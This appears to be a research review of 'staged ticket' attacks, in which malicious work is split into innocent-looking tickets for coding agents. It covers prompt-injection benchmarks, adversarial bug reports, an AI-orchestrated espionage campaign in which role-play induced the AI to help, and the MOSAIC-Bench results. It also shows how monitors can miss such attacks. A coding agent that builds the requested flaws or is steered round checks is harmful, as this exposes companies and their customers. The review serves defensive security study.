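When the questions come from different distributions, the sum of their separate excess losses replaces kΔ. The more closely a model imitates the ideal one, the closer the danger of its combined answers must be to the danger already latent in the training data.

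The bound follows from standard facts. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergences of independent answers add up to kΔ, and combining the answers cannot increase this total. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two models.

For example, with five questions and an excess loss of 0.02, R and S can differ by at most about 0.22. If the ideal model's answers were dangerous 60% of the time, the real model's would be dangerous between 38% and 82% of the time. With an excess loss of 0.4, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Excess loss adds up the errors on every word of an answer, so long answers could easily reach 0.4 even if each error is small.

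Liao and colleagues stress that the theorem does not imply that risk must grow as models get larger, or that risk appears when the training data lacks the ingredients for it. The bound works in both directions, so if a model is more dangerous than the ideal one, imitating the data better eventually lowers its risk. The bound also does not show that refusal training is useless, because a model that refuses questions differs from the ideal model, and a large Δ allows R to be far below S.

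The theorem also does not directly cover staged tickets. It assumes that each answer depends only on its own question, but a coding agent reads the code it wrote for earlier tickets.

Liao and colleagues also tested models on 600 harmful goals, each split into five questions. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the combined answers of larger models tended to be more useful to an attacker. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% of the questions outright, the highest rate of any model tested, and its combined answers were comparatively less harmful. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright and partly refused another 19.2%, but its combined answers were still among the more useful ones, so a partial refusal can still give an attacker enough help.

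Other AI models judged which answers were more useful, and some of these judges often disagreed with each other. In DecompBench, the larger Claude and GPT models completed fewer split tasks than the smaller ones. So the evidence that larger models increase the danger is mixed, and the effect of size may depend on whether the attacker wants answers or actions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack in which the attackers operated the AI themselves. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

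Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, and Anthropic said in its public announcement that they made perhaps four to six of these decisions per hacking campaign. The AI sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The attackers' software kept track of the whole operation and gave Claude separate technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also said that they worked for cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part, so the campaign is weak evidence about how well splitting up the work succeeds by itself. Claude had plenty of evidence of an intrusion, because it was breaking into systems and sorting the data it took, but the false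 story gave it an innocent explanation.

Anthropic could see the activity because all of it passed through its own service. It eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Banning accounts would work poorly against a ticket author, because the agent's account would belong to the company under attack and most of its use would be legitimate. Closing the account would stop the team's work and leave the attacker with access to the backlog.

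## How does it differ from instructions planted by outsiders?

An outsider can open an issue on a public GitHub project and use it for prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI wrongly treats as instructions from someone entitled to give them. The project's maintainers want their agent to sort the issue or fix a bug, but the agent follows the outsider's instructions to do something else, such as reveal a password.

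A compromised ticket author has authority that an outsider lacks, though both can write in the same tracker and misuse the same agent. An outsider may report a bug but has no right to give the maintainers' agent orders, whereas requesting work is a ticket author's job. An agent that carries out the author's malicious ticket is therefore obeying someone it is supposed to obey.

### Who is entitled to instruct the agent

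A language model receives its developer's instructions and the text of an issue in a single stream. Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable way to tell one from the other. As a defence, a developer can try to separate the two by putting markers around outside text and telling the model to treat it as information only, by training the model to ignore orders in that text, or by building the agent so that outside text cannot trigger sensitive actions.

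All of these defences depend on deciding whose text to trust. They treat an outsider's planted command as untrusted, so the agent should ignore it, but they treat a compromised ticket author's text as trusted. Treating all tickets as untrusted would not help, because the agent would then have no work to do.

Even with outsiders the separation is incomplete, because a bug report is also part of the task. An agent fixing wrong delivery dates, for example, has to rely on what the customer wrote about them. A maintainer usually decides which reports the agent should work on, and this can give an outsider's words the maintainer's authority.

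Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe a 2025 test of a company's assistant for GitHub issues. They considered two attackers: an outsider who could only read the code and open issues, and an owner who could also change the code and start the assistant by tagging an issue. The assistant's developers had assumed that anyone who tagged an issue consented to everything the assistant did in response. Eykholt and colleagues rejected this assumption because an issue can contain hidden commands. With a staged ticket, by contrast, the manager who assigns it can read all of its text and still not know its purpose.

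### How often agents obey planted commands

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested whether the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop would carry out malicious instructions placed in issues or in related material such as comments and PDF files. According to Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the study, *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the researchers turned six legitimate issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious variants. They ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, and the agent took the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%).

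Almost all rejections came from the models, not from the agent software around them. According to a blog post on the study, *IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate* (2026), the model refused outright in 82.9% of the 1,400 blocked runs and distrusted the source of the instruction in the other 17.1%. Judging the source therefore stopped about 240 attacks, or 6% of all runs. The researchers also tried marking outside text as data, but according to the post, this did not prevent the attack in any configuration they tested. Success rates ranged from 24.9% for instructions meant to overload the computer to 96.6% for instructions to install an attacker's package.

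The 66.5% figure is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Promptfoo points out that all the variants come from six issues and that the developer gave the agent the same request each time.

Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a smaller test from April 2026, found much more resistance. It gave agents 35 bug-fixing tasks with planted instructions, along with a general warning about such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 68.6% of the planted instructions and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, 88.6%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o resisted 85.7% and GPT-4.1 97.1%. Instructions in the issue text were still among the harder ones to resist, possibly because an agent has to read the issue closely to do the task. Sonnet 4.6 resisted eight out of ten of these, and GPT-4.1 nine out of ten.

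Models can evidently get better at ignoring commands that don't belong in a bug report, but there is little reason to expect this to protect against staged tickets, which contain only requests that are normal for a ticket.

### Issues that ask for an insecure fix

Two studies examine cases that fall between planted commands and staged tickets. In both, the issue steers the agent towards an insecure change that looks like part of the task.

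Peng, Song and colleagues (*When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, 2026) took real bugs from SWE-bench, a standard set of coding tasks, and added to each issue a suggestion that would introduce a particular kind of weakness. They tested three agent programs with four models each. An attack counted as a success only if the agent's change fixed the original bug, passed all the tests and contained a weakness. When any of four kinds of weakness counted, success rates ranged from 18.1% to 62.9%, depending on the agent and model. With the original issues, 0–6.0% of the fixes had such a weakness.

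Anyone who reads one of these issues can see the insecure suggestion for how the agent should write the fix. The harmful intent is not visible, because the suggestion looks like ordinary advice from a developer and comes with a plausible reason.

Most successes involved one kind of weakness, for which the suggestion resembled work developers often request. For the other three kinds, the success rate exceeded 10% in only three of 36 tests and was often zero. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model judged whether each fix was vulnerable, and that model was also one of the four tested.

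A general reminder to write secure code helped only a little. For the most successful kind of weakness, it lowered the attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3% for Kimi-K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% for Qwen3-Coder. Peng and colleagues also gave Kimi-K2 the malicious suggestion but replaced its earlier steps with those from a run on the original issue. It still wrote a vulnerable fix in 47.5% of cases, so a monitor that checks only which files an agent opens and which commands it runs could easily miss the attack.

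Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, had an AI model write 51 false bug reports about five well-known Python projects. They gave the reports to one agent, SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent produced a change for every report, and 46 of the changes (90%) did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen reports were meant only to waste computing power and reviewers' time, and all 13 worked. Of the 38 meant to weaken the software or the systems that test it, 33 worked.

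These reports also state the requested change but hide its intent behind a made-up complaint, which gives the agent an innocent reason to make the change. A software developer and a security specialist read the reports and found them plausible at first glance. On a closer look, they thought a person could have stopped most of them, and some contained requests that should have raised immediate suspicion.

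Prompt-injection filters flagged only three of the 51 reports, probably because most had no planted command to find. The best filter was a general-purpose model asked whether a report looked suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 and wrongly flagged three of 100 genuine issues. Adding an automated review of the finished code raised the number caught to 35, provided a person read the reviewer's comments and acted on them. The project's own tests were less useful, because 35 of the 51 changes caused no new test failures.

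Both studies used models from 2025, so current agents may do better or worse. The attacker in both could be an outsider, but a product manager could file the same text. This makes the studies the closest evidence on a single malicious ticket that asks for a weak design. Przymus and colleagues mention that a project could limit its agent to reports from trusted contributors, which would block outsiders but not a compromised ticket author.

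They also expect that attackers could make detection harder by splitting the malicious content into several stages. In their attacks, a careful reader of one bug report had a fair chance of noticing the problem, whereas one staged ticket contains much less to notice.

### What people hide from each other on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives. The search included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. About 4.9 million items had hidden text of some kind. AI models screened these, a program removed text copied from projects' own templates, and people checked the remaining 5,251. In 2,281 of them, the hidden text was meant for an AI.

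| Use of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | One agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A template tells agents to leave a section for a person to fill in |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An outsider tries to obtain a project's credentials |

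Harmless uses outnumbered attacks by about 52 to one, and only one item in 3.3 million contained an attack. But the attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent run by the project, usually one that sorted new issues, and 19 targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies. The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets such as passwords.

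Most of the attackers were outsiders. Of the 43 attacks, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. The other 13 came from the account that owned the project, but 11 of these were bait that one person had set for visitors' agents.

One attack more closely resembles a malicious ticket. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player requested a new command and hid text in the request telling the agent to give that player a secret benefit and keep it from reviewers. Players were entitled to suggest features and the agent was supposed to build them, so the player did not have to disguise the request as an order from the maintainers. Unlike a staged ticket, the request revealed its purpose to the agent.

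To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five recent models in a simulation. Four models never obeyed. The fifth, a small, fast model of the kind suited to high-volume sorting, carried out eight of the attacks at least in part. Each model gave only one response and its tools were not real, so these results don't predict how often the attacks succeed in practice.

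Removing the hidden text stopped every attack, but removing it everywhere would also break its harmless uses. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend that projects remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep what their own members write. This rule makes sense against outsiders, but a staged ticket would pass the filter because it has no hidden text and its author is a team member.

The search covered only hidden text in public projects, so it would have missed any attack written in visible text. The small number of attacks it found is therefore not evidence that malicious tickets are rare.

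### The Cline package

In February 2026, a flaw in how Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, handled GitHub issues led to an unauthorised release of its software. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company had set up an AI agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. On January 1, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an attacker could use a malicious issue to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software through the agent.

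Cline did not act on the report until Khan published the problem on February 9. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On February 17, somebody used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code in it and described the effect on users as low.

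Nobody has publicly established who did it. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the same flaw. According to a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the suspected attacker's account had opened and closed a series of test issues by January 31, more than a week before Khan went public.

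The attacker didn't need to work at Cline or get approval from anyone there. Cline responded by removing its issue-sorting agents and limiting any future automation to reading, with no ability to run commands. That is practical for an agent that only sorts issues, but a coding agent must be able to change code.

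## How does it compare with supply-chain attacks on software teams?

People who installed the altered version of Cline's program got it from the usual place, under the company's own name. That made the incident a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software, tools or updates they trust. A compromised ticket author at a software company could reach that company's customers in the same way. The ticket author would only have to request work, without tampering with code, packages or build machines as a typical supply-chain attacker does.

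### Where a supply-chain attack can enter

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security guidelines that software producers and their customers can adopt in stages. Its list of threats runs from the software's producers to its users and includes a known example for each point of entry.

| Label | Where the attack enters | SLSA's example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The producer | SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program, was itself malicious |
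| B | Writing and reviewing the source code | A contractor for SushiSwap added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor |
| C | The system that stores the source code | An attacker broke into the server that held the code of the programming language PHP |
| D | The instructions for a build | Someone published a version of The Great Suspender that did not come from its stated source code |
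| E | The build process | Intruders at SolarWinds inserted malicious code during each build |
| F | Publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to Codecov's download site |
| G | The distribution channel | A researcher ran copies of package registries that could have served malicious packages |
| H | The customer's choice of package | An attacker uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to Browserify's |
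| I | Use of the software | An attacker could log in with a default password that nobody changed |

Most software also includes dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote. Every dependency has its own producer, source code and build process, so all the threats on the list apply to it too.

SLSA (2025) released the current version of the guidelines, 1.2, in November 2025. This version added requirements for how teams write, review and store source code. According to SLSA's summary of its current work, requirements for handling dependencies and for securing the computers that run builds are still drafts.

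### The ticket comes before the source code

A compromised ticket belongs before B on this list, at the point where somebody requests the work. SLSA has no entry for that point. Its threats to source code begin when someone tries to introduce a change, and by then the agent has already accepted the task.

SLSA's general definition of a source threat could still include the ticket attack. It covers any change an adversary introduces that does not reflect the producer's intent, and no honest company intends to ship a vulnerability. In practice, however, a team judges whether a change is intended by comparing it with the recorded request, which in this attack is a ticket the attacker wrote.

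Two entries under B resemble this attack. One is tricking a reviewer into approving malicious code that looks harmless, which SLSA does not currently address. The other concerns a person who controls two accounts and uses one to approve the other's changes, and it includes the case where the second account is a robot that the person can influence. An engineer who writes a ticket for a coding agent and then approves the agent's pull request would fit this description. SLSA recommends keeping robots out or requiring more human review. A product manager who writes the ticket and leaves the approval to an honest colleague would not break the rule.

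SLSA therefore covers some ways of getting a malicious ticket's code approved, but not the ticket itself. It also doesn't cover code quality, so a product can meet SLSA's requirements and still contain vulnerabilities.

### What a signature proves

Software companies sign their releases digitally. A valid signature shows that someone with the company's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Provenance, as SLSA defines it, is a signed record of how a build system produced a file, including the source code and instructions it used. A customer can check this record against what they expect, such as the official repository and the usual build steps. At SLSA's higher build levels, the build platform creates the record itself and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building, which makes forgery harder.

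Signature and provenance checks work against an attacker who swaps in different code or builds from an unofficial copy. They don't catch a flaw requested through a compromised ticket, because the agent writes it into the official repository, a reviewer approves it, and the usual pipeline builds and signs the release. The provenance record for the flawed release is therefore accurate.

SLSA compares its guidelines to the food safety rules that make an ingredient list credible, such as requirements for clean factories and tamper-proof seals. In this analogy, the ticket author has changed the recipe, and the factory follows it in clean conditions and seals the jar properly.

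After someone found the flaw, provenance would still help the company work out which releases contain the affected code and rule out tampering during the build.

### SolarWinds: tampering with the build

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports the chief executive's statement that intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. An earlier timeline in The Hacker News (2021) gave September 2019. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. From February 2020, they put malicious code into a file included in Orion's official updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

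The security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, found the tool that did this. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the tool waited on a build server until Orion was compiling, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original afterwards. The attackers also added safeguards against failed builds, because a failed build might have alerted the developers.

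SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the intruders broke into fewer than 100. An official at the National Security Council said nine federal agencies were among the victims.

As in the SolarWinds attack, a flaw from a malicious ticket would reach customers through official updates, and they would have just as little reason to distrust it. But the attacker would not need access to the build server or a custom tool to tamper with it. A second build on a clean computer could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the Orion updates did not match the source code that the company's developers had written. A second build would reproduce a flaw from a ticket, because the flaw is in the source code.

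### XZ Utils: a contributor who earned trust

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first change in October 2021 and contributed useful work for more than two years. In 2022, several accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control of what he called an "unpaid hobby project". By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published their first release in March 2023 and the first one with a backdoor in February 2024. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

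Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored releases. The repository held some of the malicious files, but the code that activated them was only in the release packages.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Few Linux distributions had adopted the backdoored releases by then, and most of those had included them only in their own pre-release versions.

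The XZ Utils backdoor resembles a malicious employee's ticket attack more closely than the SolarWinds attack does. The attacker, known as Jia Tan, was entitled to change the code and sign releases, so the signatures were genuine. The backdoor also relied on a change that another suspicious account had contributed in June 2023, which could have been an ordinary performance improvement. Staged tickets similarly rely on changes that look reasonable when they arrive.

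But Jia Tan needed more than a year to gain direct access to the code, and then had to write and hide a backdoor. A ticket author can start at once, because the agent already has access to the code and does the programming. The change also has an apparent business purpose, so it needs less disguise.

The chance of discovery may differ too. *Lessons from XZ Utils*, by Cable and Black of CISA, credits open source with letting a developer, Andres Freund, spot the attack before it did much harm. Freund could compare the release packages with the public repository. Customers of a company that keeps its source code private could not do this, and even if they could, the comparison would not expose a flaw that was in both the source code and the release.

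### Miasma: stolen credentials and coding agents

In June 2026, Miasma, a worm (malware that copies itself between systems), spread through GitHub and the JavaScript package registry npm. The security company Tenable traced the campaign to a developer's stolen credential, which had been in data collected by password-stealing malware for seven weeks. The campaign compromised at least 89 packages between June 1 and June 5. *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* (Paganini, 2026) reports that GitHub staff had to disable the affected repositories, some of which held core parts of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

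Earlier versions of the malware ran when a developer installed an infected package. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the version that hit Microsoft ran when a developer opened an infected project in a programming tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. On June 9, someone published what they described as the complete toolkit. Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, found that the toolkit targeted 15 coding agents.

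The campaign continued with an attack on June 24. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) relays Microsoft's report that someone took over one maintainer's npm account and used an automated process to update all the malicious packages in under three seconds.

Some of Miasma's packages carried valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, which Tenable describes as defeating the highest tier of integrity checks. NSFOCUS reports that in the first wave the attackers hijacked an automated pipeline's publishing credentials, so the provenance could be genuine even though the packages were malicious. A customer who also checked the source branch and build steps might have found something unexpected, depending on how the attackers had used the pipeline. After a ticket attack, the branch and build steps would be correct too.

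Both kinds of attack can start with a stolen account, and both exploit the access that developers give to coding agents. In Miasma, the agents and other tools set off malware that the attackers had already written, while an agent that receives staged tickets writes the harmful code itself. Miasma also stole credentials, published packages and copied itself to other projects. Defenders can watch for these actions, which a planted vulnerability does not perform.

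### Access, evidence and reach

| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Miasma | Compromised ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | The build server | The right to change and release the code | Stolen developer or publishing credentials | The right to write tickets for an agent |
| Who writes the harmful code | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker | The victim's own coding agent |
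| Main evidence | Malware on the build server, and updates that do not match the source | Files in the repository, and releases that do not match it | Malware in packages and projects | Tickets, diffs and approvals that look ordinary |
| What provenance can do | Help if intruders cannot forge it | Expose a release that did not come from the repository alone | Identify the pipeline, but not show that the code is safe | Confirm that the team built the flawed code correctly |
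| How the harm spreads | Official updates | Linux distributions that adopt the release | Packages, infected projects and further stolen credentials | The company's own systems, and any product it ships |

When the victim's agent writes the code, investigators lose a common source of clues. CrowdStrike could study the attackers' tool to learn how its developers worked, whereas the harmful code from a ticket attack would look like the agent's other work because the same agent wrote it. The attacker would also need less programming skill, but would still have to understand the product well enough to know what to request.

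A ticket attack leaves a better record in one respect, because each ticket has a date and an account name, and the pull request may link back to it. SLSA describes an optional control that would protect part of this record. The team would keep the description and discussion of every change, link them to the resulting code, and prevent anyone from editing them after approval. The control applies to the system that stores the code, so a team that keeps its tickets in a separate tracker would have to protect them there as well. Even then, the record would not show whether someone had stolen the account that wrote the ticket.

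### The "hypocrite commits" study

Before coding agents existed, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried something similar to staged tickets. They experimented on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to test whether a contributor could secretly introduce vulnerabilities into open-source software. According to It's FOSS, they used the term "hypocrite commits" for changes that seem beneficial but introduce a serious problem.

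They argued that a vulnerability often requires several conditions at once. If the existing code already meets some of them, a small and apparently useful patch can supply the rest. Patches that look harmless individually can therefore create a flaw together, and a reviewer who considers only the latest patch may see nothing wrong.

The researchers tested this on people who had not agreed to take part. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021) quotes the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which found that the researchers sent patches to kernel developers under false identities in August 2020. The dispute became public in April 2021, when kernel developers suspected that new patches from the university were part of the same research. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, told the sender to stop submitting patches known to be invalid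 and complained that this wasted developers' time.

The kernel project then banned the university from contributing. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reports that critics objected to the study because it had little outside oversight, used up volunteers' and developers' time, and might have put the kernel's security at risk. In the researchers' favour, an attacker would not ask for permission either, and reviewers who expect a test may behave differently. But a security team can get consent for such a test from a project's leaders and still keep the details from individual reviewers.

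The university's computer science department and the researchers apologised. The board still had to check the university's past work, and it reviewed 435 commits again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board found none of the study's buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel. That finding counts against any claim that the researchers had shown a complete attack, but they sent too few patches to establish how reliable kernel review is.

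According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice that it would write with researchers. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed" and confirmed the board's findings, adding one email address that the board had missed.

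Steinberg and Gal avoided this problem by running their staged tickets on isolated copies of applications, so no live project received the vulnerable code. The attacker they describe is also in an easier position than the Minnesota researchers were. A kernel maintainer has some reason to be careful with a stranger's patch, while a company's reviewer sees a change that a colleague requested and the company's own agent wrote. The Minnesota argument also relied on finding code that was already partly vulnerable, whereas a ticket author can request all the missing parts.

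The kernel's clean-up also suggests that after discovering a malicious ticket author, a company would have to recheck everything that person had requested, including the many changes that were probably harmless.

### From one ticket author to a vendor's customers

Suppose an intruder uses a product manager's account to get a vulnerability built and approved at a company that supplies software to thousands of organisations. The company is the only victim until it ships the next release. The attack then becomes a supply-chain attack, because every customer who installs the update also receives the vulnerability.

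Checking the release would do little to protect customers. The signature would be valid, and the provenance would name the right repository and build system. To customers, the honest vendor would look much like the malicious producer in SLSA's category A. SLSA says that its controls cannot directly stop such a producer, and that customers need some other basis for trust, such as the legal and reputational damage a company would suffer if it shipped harmful software. The threat of that damage does not help here, because the vendor already wants to avoid it and does not know about the flaw.

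How far the harm spreads depends on what the company sells. If it runs the software as an online service, a single flaw could expose many customers' data, but the company can fix it for everyone at once. If customers install the software themselves, the attacker has to reach each installation separately, and customers who delay installing the fix remain vulnerable. If the product is a library that other companies build into their software, the flaw can spread to those companies' customers too. SLSA describes this path for a library with an accidental vulnerability, and a deliberate one would spread the same way.

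A planted vulnerability would give the attacker less control than the SolarWinds intruders had. According to GAO, their code lay dormant for about two weeks, gathered information about the customer's systems and contacted the intruders' servers, so the intruders could choose which victims to pursue. An ordinary vulnerability doesn't contact the attacker's servers, so the attacker would have to find customers who use the affected feature and whose systems are reachable. Other criminals who discovered the flaw could also exploit it.

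The flaw would also have to survive the vendor's later testing and security audits, and it could disappear if a developer rewrote the code. Steinberg and Gal's experiments end before any release to customers, so they do not measure how often such a flaw would survive.

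## How often do coding agents build the vulnerability, and why do they not refuse?

In MOSAIC-Bench, nine coding agents given staged tickets built the intended vulnerability in 53.3–85.9% of attempts and refused almost none of the work. MOSAIC-Bench appears to be the only published experiment that follows staged tickets through to finished software and then attacks it. The success rates are well founded for the tickets that Steinberg and Gal selected. Their explanation of why the agents don't refuse depends on two further tests, one with a single direct prompt and one with memory kept between tickets, and both have problems.

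### How the experiment works

Each of the 199 series is designed to create one vulnerability in a web application. In the paper's opening example, three routine changes to how an application stores extra profile information combine to let any logged-in user save data that the application should have rejected.

In the standard test, the agent works on each ticket in a new session, and only the code carries over. Steinberg and Gal chose this setup because agents that take work from a tracker usually receive one ticket at a time.

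A program then installs the finished software in an isolated environment, waits for it to start, and carries out the attack that the series was designed to make possible. The result counts as vulnerable if the attack works, secure if it fails, and broken if the software does not compile or start. The program follows fixed steps, so the outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. This makes it firmer evidence than an AI judge's verdict, which many studies of insecure code rely on.

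The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, and the other five in the agent program OpenCode, all with default reasoning settings. Steinberg and Gal ran many trials at the same time. To check that the trials did not interfere with each other, they compared 156 results with those from running the same trials one by one, and all matched.

### Tickets selected because they work

Steinberg and Gal selected the 199 series from roughly 400 candidates, which four AI models helped generate. For each series they kept, the exploit had to work reliably on a reference version of the software built from all three tickets. This requirement caused about 45% of the rejections, more than any other, because many exploits worked only some of the time. About a fifth of the rejected candidates were too similar to series already in the set.

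The success rates therefore measure only how often an agent produces a vulnerability when given a series of tickets that can produce one. Neither these rates nor the finding that 95% of the series worked against at least one of four leading agents measures how often ordinary tickets lead to vulnerabilities. A real attacker would also choose tickets with care, so the selected series resemble a deliberate attack more than an honest backlog. But the researchers had an advantage over a product manager with no access to the code, because they could rehearse every series on a copy of the application.

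Three of the four models that helped generate candidates (GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) were also among the nine tested. This could have biased the results if models find tickets in their own style easier to follow. Those three built the vulnerability less often than the other six (60.1% against 69.9% on average), so there is no sign of bias in the expected direction, though Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that nine models are too few to rule it out.

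The benchmark also depends on the tickets looking innocent. To check this, five outside reviewers read tickets without seeing the finished code or the exploit. They were told to flag anything that looked like part of a malicious request, so they were probably more alert than colleagues in a planning meeting would be. But they read only 21 series, 11% of the benchmark, and these were the ones AI reviewers had approved most often, so they are weaker evidence about the rest than a random sample would have been.

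### How often the agents built the vulnerability

| Agent's model | Vulnerable | Secure | Broken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 171 | 28 | 0 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 131 | 55 | 13 | 70.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 136 | 58 | 4 | 70.1% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 58 | 12 | 69.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 126 | 67 | 6 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 | 66 | 10 | 65.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 123 | 76 | 0 | 61.8% |
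| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 117 | 82 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 93 | 0 | 53.3% |

The attack success rate here is the number of vulnerable results divided by the number of vulnerable and secure results, so it leaves out broken software. Counting broken software as a failed attack lowers the rate for five of the agents, by at most 4.6 percentage points, and leaves the highest and lowest rates unchanged.

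GPT 5.3 clearly did worst. The order of the agents lower in the table is less certain, because each agent has only one result per series. Chance alone could move a rate near 60% by about seven points in either direction, so the experiment does not establish that Sonnet 4.6 is safer than GPT 5.4.

Steinberg and Gal counted only two refusals in all the staged runs, both from the same series. But the agents often failed to build the vulnerability. Of the 1,790 results in the table, 583, or nearly a third, were secure. Opus 4.6 produced secure software for 93 of the 199 series.

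This qualifies one of the paper's main claims, that staging the tickets "silences both defense modes", meaning refusal and hardening. Refusal did almost disappear, but hardening may only have become less common. An agent that wrote secure code might have noticed the danger and added a check, which would be hardening, or it might have happened to write the feature safely without noticing the danger. The counts do not separate these cases, and the difference matters for predicting what an agent would do with other tickets.

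### Does the exploit test give the right answer?

Steinberg and Gal looked for false positives among 100 results that the test had marked as vulnerable. They reran each exploit on a fresh copy of the software and checked by hand whether it achieved something an attacker would want, such as reading private data. They found no false positives.

The audit sampled 100 results, 20 from each of the five most common of the benchmark's 31 classes of weakness. Those five classes account for 80 of the 199 series. Three of them contain only nine or ten series each, so the sample must have included some series more than once, with different agents, and it covered at most 65 different series. The audit is good evidence about the five common classes but provides little evidence about the other 26.

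The opposite error, in which the test marks vulnerable software as secure, is harder to assess. Steinberg and Gal argue that it is limited because every exploit works on the reference version of the software. But an agent may write the feature differently, and the prepared exploit could then fail on code that a slightly different attack would break. If this happened often, the true success rates would be higher than the published ones.

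The results also differ in how much harm they represent. In the paper's opening example, the unwanted data is saved in a part of the profile that does not control the user's permissions, so it becomes dangerous only if other code later trusts it. The test still counts this as vulnerable because, for the 17 series in this class, it checks only whether the attacker's data was saved. Other series let the attacker read files or gain extra privileges immediately. A single success rate combines these outcomes, so it measures how often agents build the intended weakness and not how much damage would follow.

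### Asking for the whole change at once

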